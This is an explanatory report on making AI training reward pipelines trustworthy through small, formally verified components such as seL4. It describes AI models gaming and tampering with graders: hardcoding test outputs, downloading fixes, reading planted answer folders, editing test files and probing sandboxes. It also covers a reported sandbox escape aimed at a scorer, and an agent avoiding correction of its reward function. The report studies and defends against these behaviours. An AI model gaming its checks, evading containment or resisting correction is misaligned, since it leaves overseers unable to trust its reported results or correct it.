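# Shrinking and verifying the trusted reward pipeline in AI training

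## What computes the reward in AI training, and what does it mean to trust it?

In reinforcement learning, an AI model produces answers to a task, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The score is called the reward. For chat assistants, it has usually come from a reward model, a second model that has learned human preferences. For mathematics and programming, developers often use an ordinary program instead, which compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the submitted code against tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that it now underlies most open reasoning models. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a typical reason for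 choosing it, which is that a programmatic check spared the developers from training a reward model whose noise might overwhelm the learning signal.

"Verifiable" means that the answers can be checked, not that the software checking them is correct. That software has bugs like any other, and it is only one part of the reward pipeline, which is the software and hardware that turn a model's output into a reward, record it, and store the resulting model. Training pushes the model towards whatever earns reward, so the model can learn to exploit a flaw that raises its scores. Computer security has an old method for software that must be correct, which is to make it as small as possible, isolate it from everything else, and prove that what remains is correct. How far this method applies to AI training depends on which parts of the pipeline must be correct and what each of them must get right.

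### One coding task, stage by stage

Suppose the task is to write a function that merges overlapping calendar bookings, with a set of hidden tests to check it. The stages below largely follow *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs.

A training step begins with the prompt. A data loader picks a task from a dataset, a template puts it in the format the model requires, and a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model takes in and produces. Small errors matter even at this stage. For example, the template supplied with the open model QwQ-32B caused a mismatch between the generating software and the training software in multi-turn tasks until a patched version appeared.

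An inference engine, a program built for fast text generation such as vLLM or SGLang, then samples several answers from the current model. It also records the probability of every token it picks, which the weight update uses later. The engine usually runs separately from the training software, so the trainer has to copy the new weights to it after each update. If the copy fails, the engine keeps generating from an old model. Verma lists a bug like this in TRL, a common training library, where in one configuration the new weights never reached vLLM after it resumed from an idle mode. The run continued without a warning, and the reward never changed.

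The next component is the grader, the program or model that decides what reward an output receives. For the calendar task, it extracts the code from the answer, builds it, runs the tests and converts the results into a number. That number can also depend on the compiler or interpreter, the test runner, the container (an isolated compartment for running programs) and the kernel (the most privileged part of the operating system, which keeps programs apart). Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) describe a grader built with these dependencies in mind in *Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark of long programming tasks. It works in a separate container on a copy of the agent's files, rebuilds the program from source, runs it as an unprivileged user and ends the program's processes before computing the reward.

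The code around the grader matters as much as the tests. Verma reports that when a reward function returned no value, the trainer silently recorded a 0. The grader can also receive the wrong input. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error at the AI company Anthropic that exposed about 8% of chains of thought, the model's written reasoning, to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected the models Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

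The trainer then converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each answer did than the others. It uses the advantages to compute a loss, and an optimizer changes the weights to reduce that loss. In verl, an open training framework, one bug counted padding (filler tokens after the end of an answer) as real text, which distorted the loss and the advantage statistics without any error message. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) documents a bug in DeepSpeed, a lower-level library. DeepSpeed splits a batch of training data into smaller parts and should add up their contributions, but from September 2024 the bug let only the first part reach the optimizer in one configuration. The researchers found it in supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, and DeepSpeed has since merged their fix.

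The last two records are the log entry and the checkpoint. The log entry should let people reconstruct what happened, and Verma recommends that it include the model revision, the framework versions, the random seeds, and fingerprints of the template and the evaluation script. Logs can also affect the run itself. Verma describes a monitor that reads the logged measurements and halts training when several of them indicate collapse, so a logging fault could stop a healthy run or let a collapsed one continue. The checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights and training state. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report*, each reinforcement learning run yields its own deployable checkpoint. Any program that can write to a checkpoint file can replace the outcome of the entire run, even if the grading was sound.

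Few developers write all of this themselves. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names verl, OpenRLHF and slime among the widely used frameworks, and slime connects two other packages, Megatron-LM for training and SGLang for generation. The pipeline that produces a single reward therefore combines large programs written by different teams, and several of the bugs above occurred where those programs connect.

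### What a single point does to the model

The step from rewards to advantages deserves a worked example, because it determines how much one wrong grade can do. The common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts, first appeared in the DeepSeekMath paper. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group:

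A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, A_i is its advantage, std is the standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the model writes eight versions of the calendar function, of which one scores 1 and seven score 0. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used the same group size and reward values. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The version that scored 1 gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, about +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.125 / 0.331, about −0.38. The eight advantages sum to zero.

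Even this small calculation depends on a programmer's choice. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate varies with the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the squared deviations by seven instead of eight gives a standard deviation of 0.354 and advantages of about +2.47 and −0.35. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gives advantages of +0.875 and −0.125.

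The update then raises or lowers the probability of each token in proportion to the answer's advantage. A clip limits how far one batch can move any token's probability, typically to within about 20% of its starting value. In the basic form, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the comments in the rewarded program get the same +2.65 as the line that made the tests pass.

The formula gives the same update whether or not the rewarded function really merges the calendar bookings, because the same numbers go into it. The model becomes more likely to write such functions even if the 1 was a false positive (a reward for an output that did not do the task). Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives."

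The effect of an error also depends on the rest of the group.

| What happened among the eight answers | Advantage of the right answer | Advantage of the false positive |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer, all graded correctly | +2.65 | no such answer |
| No right answer, one false positive | no such answer | +2.65 |
| One right answer and one false positive, both rewarded | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| One right answer rejected, one false positive rewarded | −0.38 | +2.65 |
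| One right answer rejected, nothing rewarded | 0 | no such answer |

In a group of eight answers with rewards of 1 and 0, a single success receives the largest possible advantage, because the denominator is the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all answers score the same. False positives therefore affect training most on hard tasks, where the group contains no correct answers. When all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

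### The trusted computing base and the reference monitor

In computer security, to trust a component means to depend on it, whether or not it deserves that. The trusted computing base is every part of a system whose failure could break the security property in question, so it varies with the property. For the claim that the logged reward for the calendar function equals what the tests would give, it includes the test runner, the container software, the operating-system kernel, the processor and the logging code. It doesn't include the inference engine, because a badly sampled answer can still receive a correct grade. For the stronger claim that the final checkpoint results from the recorded rewards, it also includes the inference engine, the trainer, the optimizer and the storage system.

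The classic account of what such a base should look like comes from a problem the US Air Force faced in the early 1970s. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Keeping outsiders out does not protect against a user who is already inside and can run arbitrary code. A grader that executes code written by a model faces the same difficulty, and Zeng and colleagues explicitly treat the code they grade as potentially adversarial.

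Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the Air Force, described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, another program or a device against a list of what the user may do. Anderson required any implementation to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A check that an attacker can alter is worthless. If some programs are exempt from the check, they become part of the security apparatus and must themselves meet the other two requirements. If the mechanism is too large to examine, people have no grounds for believing that it works in all cases. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equated smallness with being capable of proof.

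A system of the time shows how the requirements can conflict. On a Honeywell machine running the GCOS III operating system, hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but this confinement was off while most of the operating system itself ran, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could itself be counted as the reference monitor, but it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine. A training framework could be counted as the reference monitor too, but it would also be too large to examine. Anderson did not accept penetration testing as a substitute, because although it can find flaws, a failed attempt to break in establishes only that the state of the system is unknown.

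Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* turned similar ideas into general design principles. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. They argued for this because errors that open an unwanted path do not show up in normal use, so someone has to find them by reading the code line by line. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object and being suspicious of any shortcut that reuses an earlier result. Least privilege means giving each program only the rights its job requires.

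In the calendar task, "tamper-proof" means that the submitted function cannot change the tests, the grader or the stored score. "Always invoked" means that every reward the trainer receives comes from the grader. The trainer breaks this rule when it silently substitutes 0 for a missing reward. Formal proof is possible if the system is small enough. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* traces a line from these principles to seL4, a small operating-system kernel that was formally verified in 2009.

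The analogy with an access monitor is weaker in one respect, because a reward pipeline must also avoid wrong rejections, which an access monitor can tolerate. Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to refuse access by default, since a wrong refusal is safe and users soon notice it. In GRPO, if a correct answer wrongly gets a 0 while another answer in its group gets a 1, the update makes the correct answer less likely, and no user is there to report the error.

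### Integrity, confidentiality and adequacy

"The reward is right" can mean at least three things, and a defence of one may do nothing for the others.

The reward has integrity if the score that reaches the trainer and the log is the score the intended grader computes on the actual answer. Saltzer and Schroeder call a violation of integrity unauthorised modification. They list unauthorised release of information separately, and in a reward pipeline the information to protect is the hidden tests and reference answers. If these leak, the grader can still run exactly as written, but its score no longer shows that the model can do the task. The adequacy of the specification is a separate question of whether passing the tests amounts to doing what the task's authors wanted.

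Zeng and colleagues attacked early versions of their own graders and found failures of all three kinds. In one task, the code under test could change the stored score, a breach of integrity. They fixed this by passing the score through a channel that the code cannot write to. In another, the expected outputs were readable, and an attack passed 62 of 133 cases before they restricted the files to the system administrator's account. In the third case, a speed test reused its inputs and reported a 194-fold speed-up, compared with 38-fold for the reference solution. The test did not measure the speed they cared about, even though nobody had altered the timer or read a secret file. Their grader now varies the inputs on every timed call.

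*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward, which encourages the task, from the observed reward, which the learner receives. The two can differ because the code departs from the written specification, for example by turning a missing value into a 0 where the specification requires an error. They can also differ because of a specification gap, a difference between the specification and what its designers wanted, which can exist even when the program implements the specification perfectly.

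The same symptom can belong to either class. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a mathematics checker accepted some answers that were off by one. If the specification requires exact equality, the code is wrong. If it allows a small relative error, the code may implement the specification correctly, and the mistake is the tolerance. Without a written specification, nobody can tell which is wrong, and there is nothing to prove the code correct against.

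For coding tasks, much of the problem lies in the specification. Zeng and colleagues report that annotators who reviewed a sample of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software issues, flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified problem statements and 61.1% for tests that may reject valid solutions. Proving that the test runner executed those tests faithfully would not have fixed any of these defects.

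## Does training find and use flaws in the grading code?

Reward tampering means raising the reward by changing the grader, its inputs or its stored result instead of doing the task. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues analysed when a learner gains from tampering. Developers have since begun to publish results from their own training runs. Their models found and used flaws, but most were leaked answers and weak tests, and the grader itself stayed intact.

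### Tampering with the reward function or with its inputs

The analysis uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow means that one thing may causally affect another. The agent can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. Even then, the agent may have no incentive to influence it, because the effect along the path may be zero.

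In a textbook reinforcement learning problem, an action affects the reward only by changing the state of the world. Everitt and colleagues add the reward function to their diagram of the problem, since in practice it is a program on a nearby computer. If an action can alter that program, it can also affect the reward by changing the reward function, and the agent may gain from this reward function tampering.

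The reward function may also get its information about the world only through a camera, a sensor or a file. An agent may then gain from distorting that information, which is called input tampering. For example, a hypothetical self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving. In the calendar task, editing the test runner would be reward function tampering, and falsifying the clock readings used in a speed test would be input tampering.

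They treat gaming separately. An agent games a reward function when it collects high rewards that the function gives by mistake, without influencing the function or the information the function receives about the world. For example, an agent might write a calendar function that recognises the test cases and returns stored answers. Isolating the grader does not prevent this.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

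A small grid world illustrates the incentive to tamper. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and two numbers determine its reward:

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want diamonds and no rocks in the goal area, so the intended values are +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock. By mistake, the agent starts with these values swapped. Visiting the user's square corrects them, and stepping on either of two other squares flips one of the values between −1 and +1. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the reward is −1 under the intended values, +1 under the swapped values, and 3 if both values are +1. An ordinary reinforcement learner does best by setting both values to +1 and collecting everything.

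Everitt and colleagues trace a remedy to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007. At each step k, the agent judges possible futures by its current reward function. An ordinary learner maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future steps t, where S_t is the state and Θ_t the reward function's parameters at that step. The modified agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) instead. Flipping a parameter no longer helps it, because it still values the rocks and diamonds by the old parameters.

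The agent may still have an incentive to protect its reward function from correction. If it predicts that its later actions will follow a different function, then according to its current function it should prevent the change. In the grid world, such an agent doesn't change the numbers but does avoid the user. An agent that plans as if its current function will govern all its later actions lacks this incentive, so it neither avoids the user nor changes the numbers.

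These results depend on several assumptions:

- The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise the agent might change it to convince others that it will cooperate.
- The reward depends on the state of the world and not on the function's later parameters.
- For agents that foresee later changes, the reward function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might provoke a correction in order to learn from it.
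- Some reward function is always in place and always returns a well-defined value. The trainer that silently recorded a 0 for a missing reward shows that real pipelines can break this assumption.

Even when the assumptions hold, the principle removes only the incentive to change the reward function. A function that mistakenly rewards rocks will continue to do so, and the agent can still distort the function's inputs. Everitt and colleagues propose countering input tampering by basing the reward on the full history of actions and observations, or on the agent's own internal estimate of the world's state. The second option works only if the reward function can interpret the estimate accurately.

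The principle is also hard to apply to language models trained with GRPO, because it governs how an agent plans. GRPO reinforces any output that scored well, even if the submitted code changed the score without the model having planned it.

Developers can instead isolate the grader, which removes the path from the agent's actions to the reward function. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation or encryption will work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. A correct formal proof that submitted code cannot alter the score holds however capable the agent is, but only for the parts of the system and the kinds of attack that the proof covers.

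### Why standard theory assumes secure rewards

The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes that the reward cannot be tampered with. It defines the reward as a fixed function of the state and the action, so the learner can change the state but not the function, and nothing can alter the reward before the learner receives it. Simulators copy this structure and deliver the reward through a channel outside the simulated world. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a report on a test platform built at DeepMind, calls this the secure feedback assumption. It adds that the reward usually both measures performance and provides the training signal. Once the learner can influence the training signal, the reward is no longer a reliable measure of performance.

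Their alternative, the corrupt feedback model, separates the two jobs:

D_{t+1} = δ(S_t, K_t)

D̃_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})

At step t, the learner acts in state S_t and sends a query K_t, which in ordinary reinforcement learning is just the action. The learner's designer chooses the feedback function δ, which returns the true feedback D. The learner receives only D̃, the result of applying a corruption function c to D. The output of c also depends on the next state, which the learner's action helps produce, so the learner can influence the corruption. A separate true reward is used only for evaluation, and no action can alter it.

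In the calendar task, δ is the intended grader, and c represents anything that makes the trainer receive a number other than the intended grade. The reward has integrity if c returns D unchanged in every state the submitted code can produce. This claim is precise, so people could try to prove it for a small enough system. The model doesn't cover specification gaps, because Kumar and colleagues assume that the true reward captures what the user wants.

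REALab implements the model as a simulated three-dimensional world in which the distance between two blocks, one of them called the base block, stores the reward. The agent can push both blocks like any other object. To record a new reward, the software places the other block relative to the base block's original position. Pushing that block therefore corrupts the reward only until the next one is written, whereas moving the base block corrupts every later reward. Similarly, in a reward pipeline, changing one stored score affects one update, while changing the grader affects all the updates that follow.

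### What developers found during training

*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues at Meta, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,120 tasks in a simulated smartphone environment. Its grader compares the actions that change something, such as sending a message, with a reference sequence. It requires fixed values, such as an email's identifier, to match exactly, and uses a language model to judge free text.

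When Froger and colleagues used this grader as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write messages so convoluted that the judge accepted them even though they contained no meaningful answer. This happened in search tasks, where the grader examines only the agent's final message. They added the same check on message style for all tasks and report that it prevented hacking in later experiments. They don't say how many runs were affected or how often the judge failed.

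This was gaming, since the judge read exactly what the agent had sent. It also suggests that a grader's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicts how reliable it will be in training. The grader agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 benchmark attempts by various models, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. Training is a harder test because it reinforces any rare answers that the grader wrongly accepts.

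*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller record. The authors' company, General Reasoning, trained a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments, each a collection of tasks with its own grader. Copies of the model worked on the tasks together in groups of up to nine. The developers audited the environments before training and every one to three days during it, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. They searched the logs for warning signs, such as attempts to read grader files or many sessions with identical scores. They also reconstructed the work submitted in the three best sessions in each environment to see what it really did.

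By the end they had merged 305 fixes into the code of 114 environments. Some of these fixed crashes, broken tasks and wrong reference answers, so 305 is not a count of hacks. The table shows the categories they classify as reward hacks. An environment can appear in several rows, and a fix doesn't always mean the model had used the flaw.

| Where the flaw was | Fix | Environments fixed |
|---|---|---|
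| Feedback and error messages that revealed reference answers or hidden tests | Report only correctness, scores and counts | 60 |
| Scoring rules that a constant answer could satisfy | Give credit only for results better than chance | 16 |
| "From scratch" tasks that accepted work done by existing software | Inspect the source and the build before running the program | 15 |
| Solutions left in files, code history or online, and graders that relied on data the agent could change | Add tests only at grading time, clean the history, restrict the network | 14 |
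| Rewards for activity or passivity instead of results | Reward only the final outcome and compare with a passive strategy | 11 |
| Fixed test cases whose answers a program could store | Generate new cases for each build | 2 |

In one set of programming tasks, the developers removed later fixes from the code history. A later audit found that in 24 of 66 sessions, the model had instead downloaded the original code or the fix from the internet. The average reward was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the rest. The developers responded by enforcing network rules outside the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agents worked.

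Another task was to write a C compiler. One agent's submission stored the expected outputs for the public test programs. To prevent this, the environment renamed variables and changed the spacing before grading, but the submission still recognised all 518 altered test programs. It scored 1,247 points, while the best honest score was 289. With stronger alterations, it failed to recognise 98.6% of the test programs. Zarov and colleagues consider freshly generated test programs the only complete fix.

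Little in this record counts as tampering in the strict sense. One test runner read the reward from a file that the agent could have planted, but Zarov and colleagues don't report that any agent did. In 25 environments, agents probed the platform, for example by trying to stop the program that executed their commands. The attempts that Zarov and colleagues list only ended the agents' own sessions. The developers also considered a coordinated replacement of the tools that inspect the sandbox, which could hide other changes, but they had not seen this happen.

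More importantly, a runtime sandbox meant to confine submitted programs had never started, and the grader silently carried on without it. One submission, supposedly a server written in Rust, was actually running a Python program. Sessions from the model in training (the "policy") exposed many kinds of flaw before code review did, which is why Zarov and colleagues write that "the policy is the most thorough auditor".

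### How often tests accept wrong programs

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how common weak tests that training could exploit are, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. For each task, a language model received the description of the software issue, the relevant tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, then proposed up to three patches, or code changes, meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran the patches and compared the passing ones with the reference fix on further inputs.

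With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests for 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. An earlier version of the audit reported 28.6%, but for three of those tasks the supposed exploits were the reference fix itself. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate averaged 57.8% over three runs. It was 32.0% when the model could not see the reference fix, which is closer to the position of a model in training. Different behaviour is not always wrong. If only differences on inputs described in the issue are counted, the rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4, 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 with the reference fix and 10.2% for Sonnet 5.5 without it.

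Rajan also examined data that developers had already used for training. The coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B learned by imitating 5,016 recorded sessions, which its developers had kept because the resulting code passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of these with the reference fixes. In 169 cases (19.4%), the code behaved differently on an input that the issue describes. A language model reviewed those cases and judged 60 of them (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong fixes. Three model reviews gave estimates from 6.4% to 10.5%, and no person labelled any of the cases. The corresponding share was 5.4% in a second training set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% in a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces.

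Some of the wrong fixes recognised particular test inputs and returned prepared answers. Others look like ordinary mistakes that the tests missed. Seven of the nine wrong fixes in NVIDIA's data were incomplete or broke something else. All the wrong fixes are false positives, but none required a change to the grader. When Rajan asked a model to attack the grading system of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.1, every attack on the test runner, the reward file or the stored outputs failed. The only successful attack was on a proof checker.

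Models also exploit weak tests much less often than they could. On the DeepSWE benchmark, the attacker found a hack for 9 of 112 tasks (8%). Among 1,344 passing patches that leading models submitted to the public leaderboard, Rajan's reviews confirmed only 12 as wrong (0.9%). These figures are only roughly comparable, because the first is a share of tasks, the second is a share of patches, and both are lower bounds. Rajan makes no claim about the effect on training, but cites a preregistered GRPO experiment that tested this and found a difference of 0.20 points on held-out problems.

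Repairs were unreliable too. A language model wrote new tests, 105 of which either passed or failed when run on the reference fix. Of those, 65 failed, so they would have rejected a correct solution. In one run, a model acting as a judge reported that new tests had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks, but when Rajan ran those tests, only one repair worked. Rajan's own software also failed silently. One script applied the parts of a patch that fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway.

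### Planted flaws

An audit can miss a hack or mistake honest work for one. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this uncertainty by planting flaws in advance and automatically recording when a model used them. They added a simulated file system to 21 text games, including Wordle and Battleship. Depending on the game, it contained the solution, source code with a bug, or the opponent's instructions, which the model could read or edit.

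Twelve finished models each played every game in five runs of three rounds. Averaged over the four kinds of flaw, they exploited a flaw in 17.2% of runs, from 8.5% for gpt-5.4 to 28.5% for grok-4.1-fast. They exploited bugs most often (34.8%) and edited the opponent's instructions least often (3.8%). In further experiments with five models, hacking generally increased as the games became harder. An explicit ban reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. If models in training behave the same way, GRPO could compound the effect, because it gives the largest advantage to a lone false positive on a hard task.

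In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 realistic programming and terminal tasks. They placed the reference solution and the tests in a folder named "admin" and monitored access to it. Five agents attempted every task under five sets of instructions. The table shows how often the agents opened the planted files under three of those sets.

| Model | Original instructions | General warning not to exploit flaws | Told not to read the folder |
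|---|---|---|---|
| kimi-k3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| claude-opus-5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| glm-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| gemini-3.1-pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The first column is hard to interpret. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the text they reproduce only explains what the files are for. Under the original instructions, an agent could therefore open the folder without breaking any stated rule. In one session, claude-opus-5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The second column is better evidence of hacking because those agents had been warned.

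These rates don't carry over to natural flaws. The planted solution was in a readable folder, while a natural flaw may take a long search to find. But a real training environment may contain many unknown flaws, and a model in training gets far more attempts. The rates also depend heavily on the flaw. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description, four of the same models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks, but on another benchmark, EvilGenie, they hacked at most 2%.

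Both studies also tested finished models whose weights did not change, so they measure how readily the models use flaws, not whether training strengthens that tendency. Neither study gave the models a grader they could rewrite. Roth, Samanta and colleagues do cite behaviour closer to tampering, which Anthropic observed when Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes modified test files in coding work instead of writing a general solution. That observation also concerns a finished model and doesn't establish how the model acquired the habit.

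These figures count only detected tampering. In the terminal study, Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because their software monitors only the planted files. Zarov and colleagues relied on warning signs they already knew and examined only the best sessions in detail. The most serious tampering is the hardest to detect, because a program that can change its reward may also be able to change the log that would reveal the change.

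In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Raftari, 2026, *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*). The purpose of the breach is disputed. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in its first disclosure that the agents reached an answer key, while independent investigators concluded that the attack targeted the scorer. The investigators also found that some of the transcripts had been altered.

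## What has been proved about small operating-system kernels, and at what cost?

A grader that runs a model's code relies on the operating-system kernel to keep that code away from the hidden tests and the stored score. Mainstream operating systems are too large to examine completely. Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4* that they have tens of millions of lines of code. Using a common estimate of one to three bugs per thousand lines, Heiser concludes that they contain thousands of bugs.

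seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel that leaves out everything ordinary programs can do instead. It has no file system, no network software and, apart from a timer, no device drivers. It manages running programs, their memory and the messages between them. It controls access through capabilities, tokens that give the holder certain rights to one object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel. On a grading machine, the submitted calendar function could hold capabilities for its own memory and for a channel to the test runner, but none for the memory that contains the score.

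### From the specification to the machine code

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the 8,700 lines of C in seL4 follow a written specification. They used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step. The proof connects three descriptions of the system:

- The abstract specification describes what each operation does. For scheduling, it allows seL4 to switch to any program that is ready to run, or to an idle program.
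- The executable specification adds how. Programs wait in queues by priority, and seL4 searches the queues from the highest priority down. A translator generated this description from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.
- The C code is the version that runs. The team wrote it by hand, for speed, and loaded it into Isabelle using a formal definition of a large part of the C language.

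A refinement proof is a machine-checked proof that a more abstract description allows everything a program can do. Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

Both proofs use a technique called forward simulation. A relation R defines which abstract state σ matches which concrete state s. The matching must hold at the start, and every concrete step from s to s′ must preserve it:

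if R(σ, s) and s → s′, then there is a σ′ such that σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′)

In the scheduler, for example, the code picks one program from a queue. It first checks that the program is ready to run, so its choice is always one that the abstract specification allows.

In the model, user programs can change any memory they have access to, in any way. The result therefore covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones, so nobody running a grader on seL4 would need to predict what a submission might try.

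The 2009 proof covered the kernel down to its C code and assumed that the compiler translated that code correctly. The team later added a tool that compares the compiler's output with the C code's meaning as defined in the proof. The seL4 Foundation, which maintains the system, notes in *What the Proofs Assume* that some of the automatic provers used for this comparison offer less assurance than Isabelle.

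### How a finite proof covers every run

An operating-system kernel may run for years and receive requests in any order, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. A proof can cover all of them using invariants, which are properties that hold before and after every operation.

One of Klein and colleagues' examples concerns the scheduler's queues. Each program in a queue has a forward link to the next program and a back link to the previous one. The invariant is that the links agree:

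for all x and y in the queue, if next(x) = y, then prev(y) = x

The proof first shows that the links agree in the initial state. It then shows, for each operation, that if the links agree beforehand, they agree afterwards. For example, an operation that places program a in front of program b sets next(a) to b and then prev(b) to a. The invariant is false between these two writes, but seL4 permits interruptions only at a few chosen points, so no other operation runs between them. Since each of the finitely many operations preserves the invariant, the links still agree after any number of operations in any order.

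Most of the work was on operations unrelated to the queue, because the team had to show that no other write in seL4 could accidentally damage the links. Proving more than 150 invariants took about 80% of the effort in the refinement between the two specifications.

Invariants also justify shortcuts in the code. Before seL4 reuses a block of memory, it must check that nothing still refers to that block, and searching all of memory would be slow. seL4 therefore keeps a tree that records which capability came from which. Two invariants guarantee that every object in use has a capability, and that any capability for an object inside a block descends from the capability for that block. So if the block's capability has no descendants, the block contains no object in use, and seL4 can check this with a single pointer comparison.

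### Functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality

Functional correctness means that the code does what the specification describes and nothing more. It rules out crashes, buffer overflows and endless loops inside seL4, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. It doesn't show that the specification is good, since a specification could allow any program to overwrite any other.

Researchers therefore proved further theorems about the specification, which carry over to the code through refinement. One theorem establishes integrity, meaning that a program cannot change data, such as the stored score, without authorisation, and another establishes confidentiality, meaning that it cannot learn another program's data, such as the hidden tests, unless authorised.

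Both theorems require a suitable configuration. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, integrity fails if the system's designer gives two supposedly isolated programs write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between domains, which are groups of programs that take turns on the processor according to a schedule. Until 2026, developers had to fix this schedule when they compiled seL4. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, has since built and verified a way to load new schedules while the system runs. The confidentiality theorem also covers only information that seL4 stores, not what a program can infer from timing.

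### The price of the proof

Klein and colleagues recorded how much work each part took.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design, Haskell prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| Proof tools, language definitions and libraries | about 9 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | less than 3 |

The whole proof, including its libraries and generated parts, was 200,000 lines long, about 23 for every line of C. With the tools in place, the team expected a similar operating-system kernel to need about six person-years of proof work. They compared this with high-assurance certification, which by a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code would have cost $87 million for seL4 without proving the code correct.

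Verification also found 144 defects in the C code, on top of the 16 that student projects and a port to another processor had exposed before it began in earnest. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places that someone had forgotten to update, but many could still have crashed the system or opened a security hole.

Later changes can require a lot of proof work, and the number of lines changed is a poor predictor of how much. When the team added a system call that combined several existing ones, updating the proof took less than a week. Adding a new kind of capability changed less than 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and repairing the proof took about one person-year. Training frameworks change constantly, so a proof about one of them would need continual maintenance.

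Heiser writes that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. By that rule, a specification ten times as large as seL4's would need a hundred times the effort, or more than a thousand person-years at the 2009 rate. Verifying a complete training framework by hand is therefore unrealistic, but verifying a component of a few thousand lines is feasible.

### Which versions have which proofs

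Each seL4 proof applies to one processor type and one set of build options. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements by Proofcraft and Heiser (2021, *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*). "No" means none of these sources reports a completed proof.

| Processor | C code | Machine code | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, 32-bit | yes | yes | yes | yes |
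| Arm, 32-bit, hosting virtual machines | yes | no | no | no |
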